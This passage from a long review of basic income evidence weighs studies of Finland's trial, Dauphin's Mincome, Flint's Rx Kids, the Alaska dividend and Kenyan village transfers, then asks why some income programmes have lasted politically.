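The length of time could also explain some of the gap. If the German gains come partly from savings and partly from new habits, both may wear off over ten years. The Swedish result is a reason to doubt that three years of payments would raise life satisfaction for decades. Some other lottery studies find better mental health among winners, and at least one finds worse.

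### Shame, dignity and trust

None of the trials described here has published a score for how ashamed recipients felt or whether they felt respected by others, although supporters of unconditional income often say that it protects people's dignity. The 2024 review sorted 176 outcomes into seven categories, which include mental health and individual choice but not stigma, although it describes stigma as a drawback of existing welfare. *Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth* (2025) lists the outcomes measured in Baby's First Years, including happiness, stress and a scale of hope and agency.

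The closest evidence on dignity concerns control over one's life. In the German trial, the payments increased autonomy by 0.32 SD, and a quarter of recipients mentioned greater freedom of choice without being prompted. In the Stockton interviews, some recipients linked the money to dignity. They described going to social events, seeing family again and having time to help children with homework. These accounts show what dignity means to some recipients, but West and Castro did not measure it in a way that allows comparison with the control group.

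It would be difficult to tell from most trials whether unconditional payments reduce stigma, because the trials add money without changing how anyone claims benefits, as in Texas and Germany. Recipients were chosen at random, so receiving the money was not a sign of need. Feeling more in control because of an extra €1,200 a month is also different from feeling less ashamed when income stays the same.

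Finland's trial comes closer to separating the effect of unconditional payment from that of extra income, because recipients got about as much as their old unemployment benefit but no longer had to look for work to receive it. Any gain for people who stayed unemployed would therefore come from the change in rules and the certainty of the money. In a telephone survey near the end of the trial, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for controls. They also reported less mental strain and more trust in other people and public institutions, according to the official evaluation.

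Only 31% of the recipients and 20% of the controls took part in that survey, and nobody had surveyed either group before the trial. Recipients who were pleased with the payment may have been more willing to answer. If the 69% of recipients who did not answer were 0.7 points less satisfied than those who did, the average for all recipients would be about 6.8, the same as for the controls who answered.

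## Payments made to whole communities

Most of the trials in the last two sections paid people scattered across a city or a country, so they could not test whether stigma and work norms change when neighbours receive money too, or how local prices and jobs respond. When a whole town receives money, shops sell more and may hire staff or raise prices.

The drawback of paying a whole town is a weaker comparison. Researchers have to compare the town with other places, which they often choose years later. Usually they subtract the change elsewhere from the change in the town. Suppose hospital admissions fall from 100 to 90 per 1,000 people in the town, and from 80 to 78 in similar towns. The estimated effect is a fall of 8, which is correct only if admissions in both would have changed by the same amount without the payments. If the town's rate had been moving towards the others for years, some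 or all of that fall would have happened anyway. Studying thousands of residents does not solve the problem, because a factory closure or a new hospital affects them all at once.

### Dauphin: an income test open to everyone

In the 1970s the governments of Canada and Manitoba offered a guaranteed income to every household in Dauphin, a small farming town, and the countryside around it. The experiment, called Mincome, was a negative income tax. A family of four with no earnings got the equivalent of $19,500 a year in 2014 Canadian dollars, about half the median household income. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar the family earned and stopped when earnings reached $39,000. Mincome was unconditional but means-tested, and any resident whose income fell low enough could claim it.

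People already on welfare gained little. Forget (2011) explains in *The Town with No Poverty* that the main beneficiaries were groups that welfare had mostly excluded, such as old people, low-paid workers and single men considered able to work. Farming families also gained some protection against a bad harvest.

Staff knocked on every door in town, and families applied and reported their income by post. Calnitsky (2016), in *More Normal than Welfare*, estimates that 18% to 20% of residents received a payment at some point. Forget estimates that about a third of families qualified at any one time. If both figures are right, roughly two in five of those eligible may never have claimed, although the first figure counts people and the second counts families. Many would have received only small sums, so this fits models in which the burden of claiming is the same whatever the size of the payment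 and deters people with little to gain.

The budget did not rise with inflation, and new governments lost interest. Staff stored the Dauphin records without analysing them, and Forget later found 1,800 boxes of them in the national archives. Researchers therefore put together nearly all the evidence on Dauphin decades later.

**Stigma.** In August 1976, 407 adults on Mincome in Dauphin filled in a questionnaire about their lives in the community. Calnitsky compared their answers with those of 40 people on welfare elsewhere in Manitoba and 98 people in other small towns who were on neither programme but had incomes in the range Mincome covered.

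| | On Mincome | On welfare | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would go on welfare if it raised their income | 6% | – | 5% |
| Would go on Mincome if it raised their income | – | 70% | 42% |
| Never embarrassed with people outside the programme | 92% | 65% | – |
| Never had trouble in the community because of the programme | 98% | 72% | – |
| Had difficulty with banks or credit | 8% | 18% | 12% |

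People on welfare were about twice as likely as people on Mincome to have hidden their payments from workmates, friends or shops. One man described welfare as "accepting something for nothing" but joined Mincome because it might be of use to him one day.

Mincome had an income test, like welfare, so the test alone cannot explain the difference. Calnitsky points to rules that were the same for people with and without work, and to payments that came by post without a caseworker's judgement. He also thinks it mattered that officials presented Mincome as a scientific test of a policy for all Canadians. About 12% of those who gave a reason for joining said they wanted to help the research. A permanent programme could copy the rules and the postal payments, but its recipients could not say they were taking part in an experiment.

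The two groups also differed in family structure, with single parents heading just over half of the welfare households and 16% of those in Dauphin. The survey misses anyone who was too ashamed to join Mincome. Calnitsky partly addressed these problems by looking separately at Mincome recipients who had recently been on welfare. Most of the differences in answers remained, though some of those about hiding the payment shrank.

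**Work.** Mincome also paid the same benefit to households scattered across other small towns in Manitoba. *Basic Income in a Small Town* (Calnitsky and Latner, 2017) used these households to separate the effect of the money from the effect of living among people with the same offer. The table shows the share of households with earnings from a job, averaged over the months in each period.

| | Households | Before (1973–74) | During Mincome | Change (points) |
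|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dauphin | 147 | 75.3% | 60.6% | −14.7 |
| Scattered recipients | 45 | 78.0% | 66.4% | −11.6 |
| No payments | 100 | 79.0% | 75.7% | −3.4 |

Participation in paid work fell by 11.3 points more in Dauphin than among households that received no payments. The equivalent drop among scattered recipients was 8.2 points. Calnitsky and Latner attribute the remaining 3.1 points, nearly 30% of the drop in Dauphin, to community effects, such as leaving a job becoming more acceptable when others were doing it.

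The 3.1-point estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the published margins of error are probably too small. They are about as small as they would be if each month of each household's record were a separate observation, but a household with a wage in May usually has one in June. If each of the 45 scattered households counted only once, the margin of error for their participation rate during Mincome would be about plus or minus 14 points. The correct margin lies between the published one and that figure. The effect of the community could easily be zero, or several times as large as the estimate.

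The 11.3-point fall is also uncertain. In the Dauphin group, 39% of households were headed by someone over 50, compared with 13% of the unpaid group, so more people in the Dauphin group were probably close to retirement. In Winnipeg, where Mincome ran as a randomised trial, men cut their hours by only about 1%, married women by 3% and unmarried women by 4%. Even if the Dauphin figure is right, it covers only the fifth or so of residents who took part, so labour market participation across the whole town would have fallen by about 2 points if nobody else changed their behaviour.

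The fall was largest among young households (18.6 points) and single people (16.2), and smallest among couples (7.4). When asked why they had joined, about one in ten recipients gave a reason that suggested less paid work, such as studying, caring for children, illness or being unable to find a job. Only 3.4% mentioned the influence of friends or family, though people often don't notice or admit to such influence.

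**Hospitals.** In the best-known finding about Dauphin, Forget estimated that hospital stays fell 8.5% relative to those of similar people elsewhere, particularly stays for mental health problems, accidents and injuries. She used records from Manitoba's public health insurance, which began in 1970, and matched each long-term resident of Dauphin with three people of similar age, sex and family size from other small towns and rural areas. She suggests that the guarantee worked like insurance and reduced stress even in families that never received a payment.

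Green disputes that Mincome reduced hospital use in *A Reanalysis of 'The Town with No Poverty'* (2021). Dauphin's residents went to hospital more than the comparison group in the early 1970s, but the gap was already narrowing before Mincome began. It kept narrowing for seven years after the experiment, and on its pre-Mincome trend it would have closed by about 1980. Two of the largest falls came in the first year after the payments stopped and between 1981 and 1982, so the reassurance of a guaranteed income cannot explain them. After allowing for the long-term trend, Green found that hospital use in Dauphin was about 5% higher than expected during the Mincome years.

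More hospital visits would not necessarily mean worse health, because a family with a secure income can afford time off for an operation. Green's estimate is also fragile, because he read yearly averages off a published graph and assumed that the gap would have narrowed in a straight line. But he does show that Forget's data are not good evidence that a guaranteed income saves money on hospitals, a claim that campaigners still make.

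Forget's result for schools holds up better. During Mincome, but not before or after it, students in Dauphin were more likely than those elsewhere in Manitoba to continue to the last year of high school, which is the pattern a temporary payment should produce. Forget suspects that students stayed on partly because their friends did. Her figures are totals for the whole town, however, and she did not know which students' families received payments.

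### Flint: every new mother, without an income test

Since January 2024, the Rx Kids programme has offered every expectant mother in Flint, Michigan, $1,500 during pregnancy and $500 a month for the baby's first year, a total of $7,500, whatever her income. A public-private partnership funds the programme, and the charity GiveDirectly makes the payments. Flint is one of the poorest cities in the United States, and 59% of its children live in poverty.

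Hanna, Agarwal and Shaefer (2025), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers and Prenatal Care Utilization in Flint, Michigan*, compared enrolments with birth certificates and estimated take-up at about 100%. More than 90% of mothers enrolled before the birth. Applicants apply online and only have to prove that they live in Flint and are pregnant or have recently given birth. The money is tax-free and does not affect most other benefits.

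Rx Kids, like UK Child Benefit, shows that a claim form need not keep people out when everyone qualifies. It does not show how much the absence of shame contributed to take-up, because the form was also short, the sum was large, and most pregnant women were already seeing a doctor or midwife who could confirm the pregnancy and might have told them about the money.

**Births.** *The effects of the RX Kids unconditional cash prescription programme during pregnancy* (Agarwal, Shaefer and colleagues, The Lancet Public Health, 2026) used records of all Michigan births from January 2021 to June 2025 to compare changes in Flint with changes in similar Michigan cities. Before the programme, 15.1% of babies in Flint were born early and 15.8% weighed less than 2,500 grams.

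| Outcome | Change in Flint relative to matched cities (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Born before 37 weeks | −2.7 | −4.6 to −0.8 |
| Weighed less than 2,500 grams | −4.2 | −6.0 to −2.4 |
| Admitted to newborn intensive care | −4.4 | −6.5 to −2.4 |
| Mother smoked in the last three months | −1.7 | −2.4 to −0.9 |
| Mother had adequate prenatal care | +5.7 | +1.8 to +9.7 |

These are large effects for a payment of $1,500 before the birth, though mothers knew that more money was coming. The results for low birthweight, smoking and prenatal care changed less when the researchers analysed the data in other ways than those for early births and intensive care. The estimate for prenatal care seems to depend on the method and period, since Hanna, Agarwal and Shaefer had estimated a gain of 9.1 points using data that ended three months earlier.

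Hanna directs Rx Kids and Shaefer co-directs it, which is a reason for an independent team to repeat the analysis. That team could also look closely at who gave birth in Flint, where the number of births rose by about 10% in 2024. The $7,500 gives pregnant women a good reason to move to the city or use a relative's address. If the newcomers were healthier than other mothers, the average would improve without anyone's health changing. The programme's researchers found no significant change in the characteristics of women giving birth, but birth certificates record only a few of these. In Dauphin, Forget avoided the problem by leaving out everyone who had moved in or out.

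**Mothers' mental health and evictions.** The survey by Hanna and colleagues found fewer positive tests for postpartum depression and a fall of 4.2 percentage points in mothers' risk of eviction. In *New Research Shows Cash for Moms and Babies Improves Health, Stabilizes Families* (2025), the University of Michigan's Poverty Solutions describes the fall in evictions as 91%. If both figures refer to the same change, about 4.6% of mothers had faced eviction before. The survey covered just over 1,000 mothers in Flint and nearby areas, before and after the launch. If each of these four groups had about 250 mothers, the fall in evictions depends on roughly a dozen families.

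Poverty Solutions also reports that mothers felt more loved, respected and hopeful, and that their trust in healthcare institutions rose by 10 points. No other study of cash payments in rich countries discussed so far comes as close to measuring dignity. The mental health results contradict those of Baby's First Years, possibly because the Flint payments were larger, started before birth and went to all mothers. Baby's First Years is better evidence of what money alone does for a poor mother because it assigned payments randomly, but it cannot rule out that paying all mothers has an extra effect.

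**Investigations of neglect and abuse.** Before the programme, officials investigated a report of maltreatment for 21.7% of babies in Flint in their first six months. In 2024 the share was 15.5%, while it rose slightly in 21 similar cities. *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Investigations of Infant Maltreatment* (2026), by Agarwal, Shaefer and colleagues, estimates that the programme reduced the share by 7.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 12.9. Confirmed cases fell by 1.3 points, a change that could easily be due to chance.

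The study is limited by having only one treated city, Flint. To judge whether chance could explain the fall in investigations, the researchers calculated an "effect" for each comparison city as if it had launched the programme. With 22 cities in all, chance alone would rank Flint first about 4.5% of the time. The study reports a probability of 2%, which must depend on a further assumption about how chance differences are distributed. It also has only one year of data after the launch. The fall in investigations could reflect fewer reports from neighbours and doctors, perhaps because families looked less poor, rather than better treatment of babies by their parents.

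In 2026 Michigan State University announced that deaths in the first month of life had halved in Flint. The city has about a thousand births a year, so only a handful of newborns probably die there each year. BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reports that the researchers themselves were cautious about the small numbers.

By September 2025 the programme had spread to eleven Michigan communities and had paid 3,400 families. Detroit joined in February 2026, with monthly payments for six months instead of twelve, and has enrolled 2,900 families, according to the City of Detroit. The expansion should improve the evidence, because if birth outcomes improve in each new community soon after its launch, a local coincidence becomes a much less likely explanation for the results in Flint. Comparing six months of payments with twelve could also show whether the second six months matter.

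### Alaska and the Eastern Cherokee

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the state with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble it before the dividend began. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, a 17% increase.

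Jones and Marinescu think two effects cancelled out. Some people worked less because they had more money, while spending from the dividend created jobs. In support of this, they found that employment did better in businesses that sell locally, such as shops and restaurants, than in those that sell to the rest of the world.

The dividend is too small to reveal much about a full basic income. If it raised a typical adult's income by 5%, the OpenResearch trial's elasticity of −0.19 would imply a fall in employment of about 1%, or 0.6 percentage points, which would be very hard to detect in one state. Nobody can live on the dividend, so it hardly tests the social norm against living without working. The money also comes from oil and investments, so Alaskans face no higher income tax to pay for it. A national scheme funded by taxes would reduce some people's spending power while raising that of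 others, and would probably create fewer jobs than the dividend does.

The dividend may also protect children. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Bullinger, Packham and Raissian, who used year-to-year changes in its size and found that an extra $1,000 reduced confirmed cases of maltreatment by age three by 15%.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has paid its members an equal share of casino profits since the late 1990s, whatever their income. Researchers were already following 1,420 children in the area, about a quarter of them American Indian, so they had data from before the payments started, an advantage over Dauphin. Costello and colleagues (2003), in *Relationships Between Poverty and Psychopathology*, found that behavioural problems among children whose families rose out of poverty fell until they were no more common than among children who had never been poor.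 Anxiety and depression did not change.

Akee, Costello and colleagues (2010), in *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes*, compared younger Cherokee children with older ones, who had spent less of their childhood in a home receiving the payments. They used the other children in the area to allow for general trends. Payments averaged about $4,000 a year for each adult, and parents did not work less. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21.

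The casino also brought jobs and paid for tribal services. Younger Cherokee children had more years of both, as well as of the payments, so some of their gains may not come from the cash. The new jobs could also have affected the finding on parents' work by hiding a fall caused by the payments.

### Kenya: whole villages chosen at random

In rural Kenya, researchers could randomise whole communities because the payments were small by American standards and GiveDirectly was willing to pay everyone in a village. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya*, assigned 295 villages to four groups.

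| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | About $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 12 years |
| Short-term | 80 | The same amount for two years |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500 at the start |
| Comparison | 100 | None |

The researchers compared the groups after about two years, when adults in the three paid groups had received roughly the same amount. Villages with payments had more businesses and higher sales and profits than those without, with most of the gains outside farming. People did not work less overall, but some moved from working for others to working for themselves.

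The lump sum and the long-term payments did about equally well, and the short-term payments did noticeably worse. People in the short-term and long-term villages had received the same monthly payments, so the difference must come from what they expected. A family that can count on ten more years of income can risk its savings on a shop or a motorbike taxi. Many long-term recipients also turned their monthly income into a lump sum through savings clubs, whose members pool their payments and take turns receiving the whole pot.

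A two-year pilot can be a poor guide to the effects of a permanent basic income, because people's expectations about future payments affect how they use current ones. In Kenya, a short pilot would have understated the gains. In a rich country, it might instead understate the fall in work, as the OpenResearch trial may have done.

A different Kenyan trial gives the best evidence on prices. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) covers payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households across 653 villages. In the villages that received them, the payments added up to over 15% of local output. Prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. Households that got nothing also spent more, because local businesses earned more, and the researchers estimate that each dollar paid out raised local output by about $2.50.

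Shops and workshops in these villages probably had spare capacity, so they could sell more without paying for new premises or staff. The money also came from foreign donors, not local taxpayers. In a city with few empty homes, by contrast, landlords could raise rents without losing tenants.

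## Which income programmes have lasted politically

The Kenyan village payments did not depend on taxpayers' support, but a permanent national programme has to survive recessions, inflation and changes of government. Many supporters of universal payments think means-tested benefits survive these badly, and say that "programmes for the poor become poor programmes". They argue that if only poor people get a benefit, most voters pay for it and gain nothing, so politicians can cut it safely. The American Prospect's *Sustainable Social Policy* adds that some voters define themselves by contrast with the poor and think badly of both the programmes and the people in them.

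### The paradox of redistribution

Korpi and Palme (1998) argued in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* that the more a country targets benefits at the poor, the less it reduces poverty and inequality, because its budget for benefits ends up smaller.

Suppose one country spends 3% of national income on benefits and gives 80% of that to its poorest fifth, while another spends 12% and gives its poorest fifth 25%. The poorest fifth receive 2.4% of national income in the first country and 3% in the second. The first country would give them more if it spent over 3.75%, so the paradox that targeting the poor can leave them with less depends on how much targeting shrinks the budget.

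Korpi and Palme thought that the budget for benefits shrinks a lot when only the poor receive them, because middle-class voters then side with the rich to keep spending down. When the middle class also receives benefits, they argued, it sides with the working class and supports higher spending. Generous public benefits also leave better-off people with less need for private pensions and insurance, which are more unequal. In *Two decades after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"*, Gugushvili and Laenen (2021) split this argument into seven links and reviewed the evidence for each.

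| Link in the argument | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Universal benefits unite the middle and working classes and raise support for redistribution | Support is higher, but class divisions are much the same everywhere |
| More support leads to larger budgets | The two go together across countries, but generous programmes may create the support |
| Universal systems have larger budgets | Mostly true, though they are not safe from cuts |
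| Larger budgets reduce poverty and inequality more | Strong support |
| Larger budgets reduce private provision | Little evidence, and it conflicts |
| Private provision increases inequality | Some support, mainly for pensions |
| Universal systems therefore redistribute more | Disputed |

Even the best-supported link in the argument has exceptions. Australia spends two thirds as much as Norway on cash benefits but gives its poorest fifth as large a share of national resources. The links about voters are the weakest, and Palme and Korpi had no data to test them.

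Palme and Korpi's argument favours Swedish-style pensions and sick pay more than a basic income. They argued that equal payments to everyone reduce inequality less than benefits linked to past earnings do. A low flat payment does not protect a well-paid worker's standard of living, so she buys private insurance and has little reason to vote for a larger payment.

### Why the re-tests disagree

Palme and Korpi compared 11 rich countries around 1985. Lane Kenworthy repeated the comparison with later data and found that the link between more targeting and less redistribution weakened and had disappeared by about 2005. Denmark had started to target more but still redistributed a great deal, while American benefits had become more universal as the state pension system matured.

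Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist (2016), in *For the Poor, but Not Only the Poor*, extended the comparison to 25 countries in the mid-2000s. They measured targeting with a concentration coefficient, which is negative if poorer households get more than an equal share of benefits, zero if everyone gets the same amount, and positive if richer households get more. If the paradox held, countries with higher coefficients would reduce inequality more. The correlation was only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.20 when they left out taxes, but with 25 countries even that could easily be due to chance.

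Denmark, Australia and the United Kingdom had the most strongly targeted benefits, yet Denmark reduced inequality far more than the other two. Marx and colleagues think means-tested benefits work best in countries that also have large programmes for the middle class. Among the 18 countries with suitable data, those that targeted means-tested benefits more tightly at the poor tended to redistribute more, but the correlation (0.33 in size) is not statistically significant with so few countries. Gugushvili and Laenen point out that a strong sense of solidarity could produce both generous benefits and equal wages, in which case benefit design would explain less than it seems to.

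The paradox weakens when the sample includes countries such as Italy, Spain and Greece, which were not among the original 11. Benefits there go largely to people with secure jobs, so they are neither targeted at the poor nor very redistributive.

Findings also depend on how targeting is measured. A concentration coefficient reflects who is poor as well as the benefit rules, so a child benefit for every family looks targeted in a country where most families with children are poor. Jacques and Noël therefore measured the rules more directly, in 20 countries between 2000 and 2011, by combining the share of benefits that are means-tested with the private share of all social spending. They found that the paradox still held, as more universal systems spent more and the higher spending reduced poverty. But part of this result is arithmetic, because a country with high public spending tends to have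 a low private share and so scores as more universal.

Brady and Bostic (2015), reviewed by Gugushvili and Laenen, measured universalism and targeting on separate scales instead of as opposite ends of one. Across 37 countries, both were associated with larger benefits. Targeting was also associated with weaker public support for redistribution, but it had no clear relationship with poverty once they controlled for benefit size.

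All these comparisons are mainly between countries, while the paradox is a claim about how politics develops within a country. *The Paradox of Redistribution in Time* (Garcia-Fuente, 2021) tracks 53 countries from 1967 to 2018, using 479 household surveys. Where benefits were at first strongly focused on the poor, redistribution grew as benefits spread to richer people. In the United Kingdom, the poorest fifth received 37% of benefits in 1974 and 16% in 2018. Over the same period, benefits went from reducing inequality by 7 points to reducing it by 18 points on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100.

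In Latin America, benefits began with the better-off and have been slow to reach the poor. The poorest fifth of Mexicans received under 2% of benefits in 1984 and 10% in 2018, but benefits still reduced inequality by only 2.2 points. Garcia-Fuente does not claim that the spread of benefits caused the changes. Ageing probably explains part of the British trend, since a country with more pensioners spends more on pensions at every income level. The British pattern fits the paradox but not the saying, because the system began with the poor and grew by adding other people.

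The type of benefit also matters. *In Search of a Paradox of Redistribution* (Coady, 2023), a study of 28 rich countries, found strong support for the paradox in social insurance, which is mostly pensions. Countries that gave less weight to past earnings in setting pensions spent so much less on them that they redistributed less. The study found little support for the paradox in social assistance, such as means-tested help and child benefits. For all benefits together, the paradox appears if gains to the middle are given some weight, but not if only money that reaches the poorest fifth counts.

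Coady thinks case studies would show more than correlations, and suggests Finland. Finnish social assistance fell from about 10% of household income at the end of the 1980s, and the government means-tested a growing share of it. At first better targeting made up for the lower spending, and the gain in social welfare from assistance peaked at 17.5% in 1995. As spending kept falling, the gain dropped to 11% by 2010. This fits the paradox, but Finland also had a deep recession in the early 1990s, which could have led to cuts under any system.

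A basic income for working-age adults resembles social assistance more than an earnings-based pension, so the stronger half of Coady's results provides little evidence about it.

### American spending since 1979

*Targeting vs. Universalism, and Other Factors That Affect Social Programs' Political Strength* (Greenstein, 2022) found that US federal spending on the main means-tested programmes rose by 280% between 1979 and 2019, after allowing for inflation and population growth. Spending rose by 154% on the three largest programmes without an income limit, which are Social Security, unemployment insurance and Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people. Greenstein founded a Washington think tank that works to protect programmes for people on low incomes.

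The means-tested programmes differ greatly within this total. The amounts below are in billions of 2019 dollars, with the 1979 figures scaled up to the 2019 population.

| Programme | 1979 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid and children's health insurance | 59.7 | 427.8 | +617% |
| Subsidies for private health insurance | 0 | 48.6 | New |
| Tax credits for workers and children (refunds only) | 3.7 | 88.1 | 24 times as large |
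| Food stamps (SNAP) | 32.8 | 63.5 | +94% |
| Supplemental Security Income (cash for old and disabled people) | 25.3 | 56.0 | +121% |
| Cash welfare (AFDC, later TANF) | 31.8 | 19.6 | −38% |

Health programmes account for about three quarters of the growth in this table. Medical costs also pushed up Medicare spending, so a fair comparison would leave health out of both groups. Spending on the other four programmes rose by 143%, and nearly two thirds of that increase came from the tax credits.

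Of these programmes, cash welfare is the closest to an unconditional payment for people of working age, and it shrank more than the table shows, because by 2019 states spent only about a fifth of TANF money on cash assistance. It also reaches a much smaller share of eligible families than it did in the mid-1990s.

Unemployment insurance has no income limit, but it also mostly pays people who many voters think could be working. Congress cut it in the early 1980s, and many states have since shortened it or made it harder to get. The share of unemployed people who received it fell from 41% in 1979 to 28% in 2019, though changes in the kinds of jobs people do explain part of the fall. Greenstein concludes that comparing welfare with Social Security confuses the effect of having an income limit with the effect of whether recipients work or have worked.

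Evidence from other countries also does not clearly show that universal programmes fare better when governments make cuts. Paul Pierson found that the Reagan and Thatcher governments cut means-tested help less than universal unemployment and child benefits. In a study of 18 countries between 1990 and 2002, Nelson found that social insurance held its value slightly better than means-tested assistance, but in nearly half the countries assistance did better than at least one insurance programme. Gugushvili and Laenen conclude that universal systems have larger budgets but no special protection from cuts.

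### Universal payments under pressure

Alaska has paid its dividend every year since 1982. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the oil fund's earnings on state government. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 a person. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature has to approve the dividend every year like other spending, whatever the formula in state law provides. Since then, legislators have usually paid much less than the formula amount. In 2025 they paid $1,000, when the formula would have given about $3,800. The first dividend was also $1,000, equal to about $3,300 in 2025 prices.

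Alaska has no state income tax, which helps explain why a payment to every voter proved so easy to cut. A $1,000 cut costs a family of four $4,000, whether it earns $30,000 or $300,000. The richer family might lose more if the state balanced its budget with an income tax instead. Well-off voters benefit from a universal payment, but they may benefit more from avoiding the tax that would protect it.

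Iran introduced a near-universal payment in December 2010, when the government sharply raised the prices of fuel and bread and gave the money back in cash. Each person got 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the time and more than a quarter of the median household's income per head. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no sign that the payments reduced work, except perhaps among young people with weak ties to the labour market. The government kept the amount the same for more than a decade while prices rose roughly tenfold, so by 2022 the payment had lost about nine tenths of its value. That year the government replaced it for most people with larger payments that varied with income.

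Britain's Winter Fuel Payment went to nearly all pensioner households from 1997. In July 2024 the new Labour government limited it to pensioners on means-tested benefits, and about 10 million people lost payments of up to £300. The change was very unpopular, and Labour did badly in local elections the following May. In June 2025 ministers restored the payment for pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000, about nine million people in England and Wales. The government now pays richer pensioners too and recovers the money through tax, so poorer pensioners no longer have to claim Pension Credit to get the payment.

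While the restriction lasted, it drew attention to Pension Credit. The 44% rise in applications described earlier amounts to roughly 98,000 extra claims in a year. Even if officials had accepted them all, these claims would have reached only about a tenth of the 950,000 eligible families who were missing out. Tying a popular payment to a means-tested benefit raised claims more than years of advertising had, but most of the poorest non-claimants still received neither the payment nor the benefit.

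The United States came close to a universal child payment in 2021. Congress raised the Child Tax Credit from $2,000 to $3,000 a child, or $3,600 for children under six, and for the first time gave the full amount to parents with no earnings. The Treasury paid half of it monthly from July to December, reaching about 61 million children by the end. Child poverty, counting benefits as income, fell to 5.2% that year, then rose to 12.4% in 2022 after the larger credit and other pandemic help had ended.

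Congress had passed the expansion for one year only. Extending it would have cost more than $100 billion a year and needed every Democratic vote in an evenly divided Senate. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, refused to support it, partly because the credit had no work requirement. A narrower expansion passed the House in 2024 by 357 votes to 70 but failed in the Senate. In 2025 Congress raised the ordinary credit to $2,200 and linked it to inflation, but parents without earnings still get nothing.

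### Means-tested programmes that grew

The number of taxpayers receiving the Earned Income Tax Credit rose from about 7 million in 1979 to nearly 27 million in 2019, and the average refund rose from $995 to $2,451 in 2018 dollars. Presidents of both parties signed expansions, and since the 1986 tax reform the credit has risen automatically with prices.

Food stamps have lasted since the 1960s without being universal or reserved for workers. Greenstein says this is because the programme pays for food rather than handing over cash, because food retailers gain from it, and because Congress renews it in the same bill as farm subsidies, so members from cities and farming areas need one another's votes. Congress cut food stamps in 1981–82 and 1996, and each time later Congresses more than made up for the cuts.

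The law that raised the Child Tax Credit in 2025 also made the largest cut in the history of food stamps, about $187 billion over ten years, or roughly a fifth. It extended work rules to people aged up to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. From October 2027, states with high rates of payment errors will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, which the federal government has always paid in full. Greenstein had listed full federal funding as one of the things that protect a programme, because states tend to cut programmes they help pay for. Food stamps recovered twice before, but states didn't have this reason to cut them then.

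Canada ended up spending more on poor children after it replaced its universal family allowance, paid from 1945 until 1992, with a credit based on income. The Canada Child Benefit, which followed in 2016, is more generous to low-income families and still reaches most parents. Britain has moved partly in the same direction by taking Child Benefit back from high earners.

### What protects a programme

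The table sets the programmes described above against four features that might explain their fortunes.

| Programme | No income limit | Linked to work | Own source of money | Rises with prices | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska dividend | Yes | No | Yes | No | Survived, worth about 70% less than in 1982 |
| Iran's cash payment | Almost | No | Partly | No | Lost about 90% of its value |
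| UK Winter Fuel Payment | Until 2024 | No | No | No | Cut, then mostly restored |
| 2021 US Child Tax Credit | Almost | No | No | No | Expired after a year |
| US Social Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grew, with cuts for future pensioners |
| US unemployment insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some states | Reached fewer people |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | No | Yes | No | Yes | Grew |
| Food stamps | No | For some | No | Yes | Grew, then cut in 2025 |
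| US cash welfare | No | Since 1996 | No | No | Shrank |

Universality did not protect the value of any of the first four payments. The Winter Fuel Payment suggests that universality may make a payment harder to abolish outright, but that case may also reflect the fact that pensioners are a large group that votes at high rates and attracts sympathy.

A programme's link to work explains its political durability better, though the kind of link matters. Unemployment insurance eroded even though it requires a work record, while Supplemental Security Income more than doubled without requiring one. Cash welfare and unemployment insurance both pay people who are not working and who many voters think could be. A basic income would also pay these people, along with everyone else. None of these cases shows whether voters would judge it by its typical recipient or by the recipients they disapprove of.

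Having its own source of money helped Social Security, whose recipients can point to the contributions they have paid. A separate source of money helped Alaskans less, because they had paid nothing into the oil fund and their legislature could spend its earnings on something else. In Iran, the payments cost more than the government raised from higher energy prices, so the rest of the budget had to cover the shortfall.

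Automatic increases are the explanation that best fits the pattern in the table. The three programmes indexed to prices nationwide all grew, while most of the others lost value or recipients. When Congress replaced AFDC with TANF in 1996, it fixed the federal grant at about $16.5 billion a year, and inflation has since cut the grant's value by about half without any further vote. But politicians are more likely to index programmes they want to keep, so indexing may partly reflect support rather than cause programmes to last.

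Automatic increases probably matter because voters react less to losses they cannot easily see, such as those from inflation. The standard Winter Fuel Payment had been £200 since 2000, apart from temporary top-ups, and inflation had taken away nearly half its value before 2024 without much protest. When ministers took the rest away in a single winter, they had to retreat within a year. In the United States, a 1983 law raised the full pension age from 65 to 67 gradually, over several decades. That lowers monthly pensions by up to 14% for people born in 1960 or later, and Congress has never undone it. The 2021 Child Tax Credit payments were easy to lose for different reasons. They ended automatically under the law, so opponents did not have to vote to take money from anyone, and families had received only six of them.

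This comparison covers only nine programmes, and several of their features overlap, so it cannot cleanly separate the causes of political durability. It does suggest that a government that wants a payment to last should index it and avoid an expiry date, whether or not the payment has an income limit.

### Guaranteed income after the pilots

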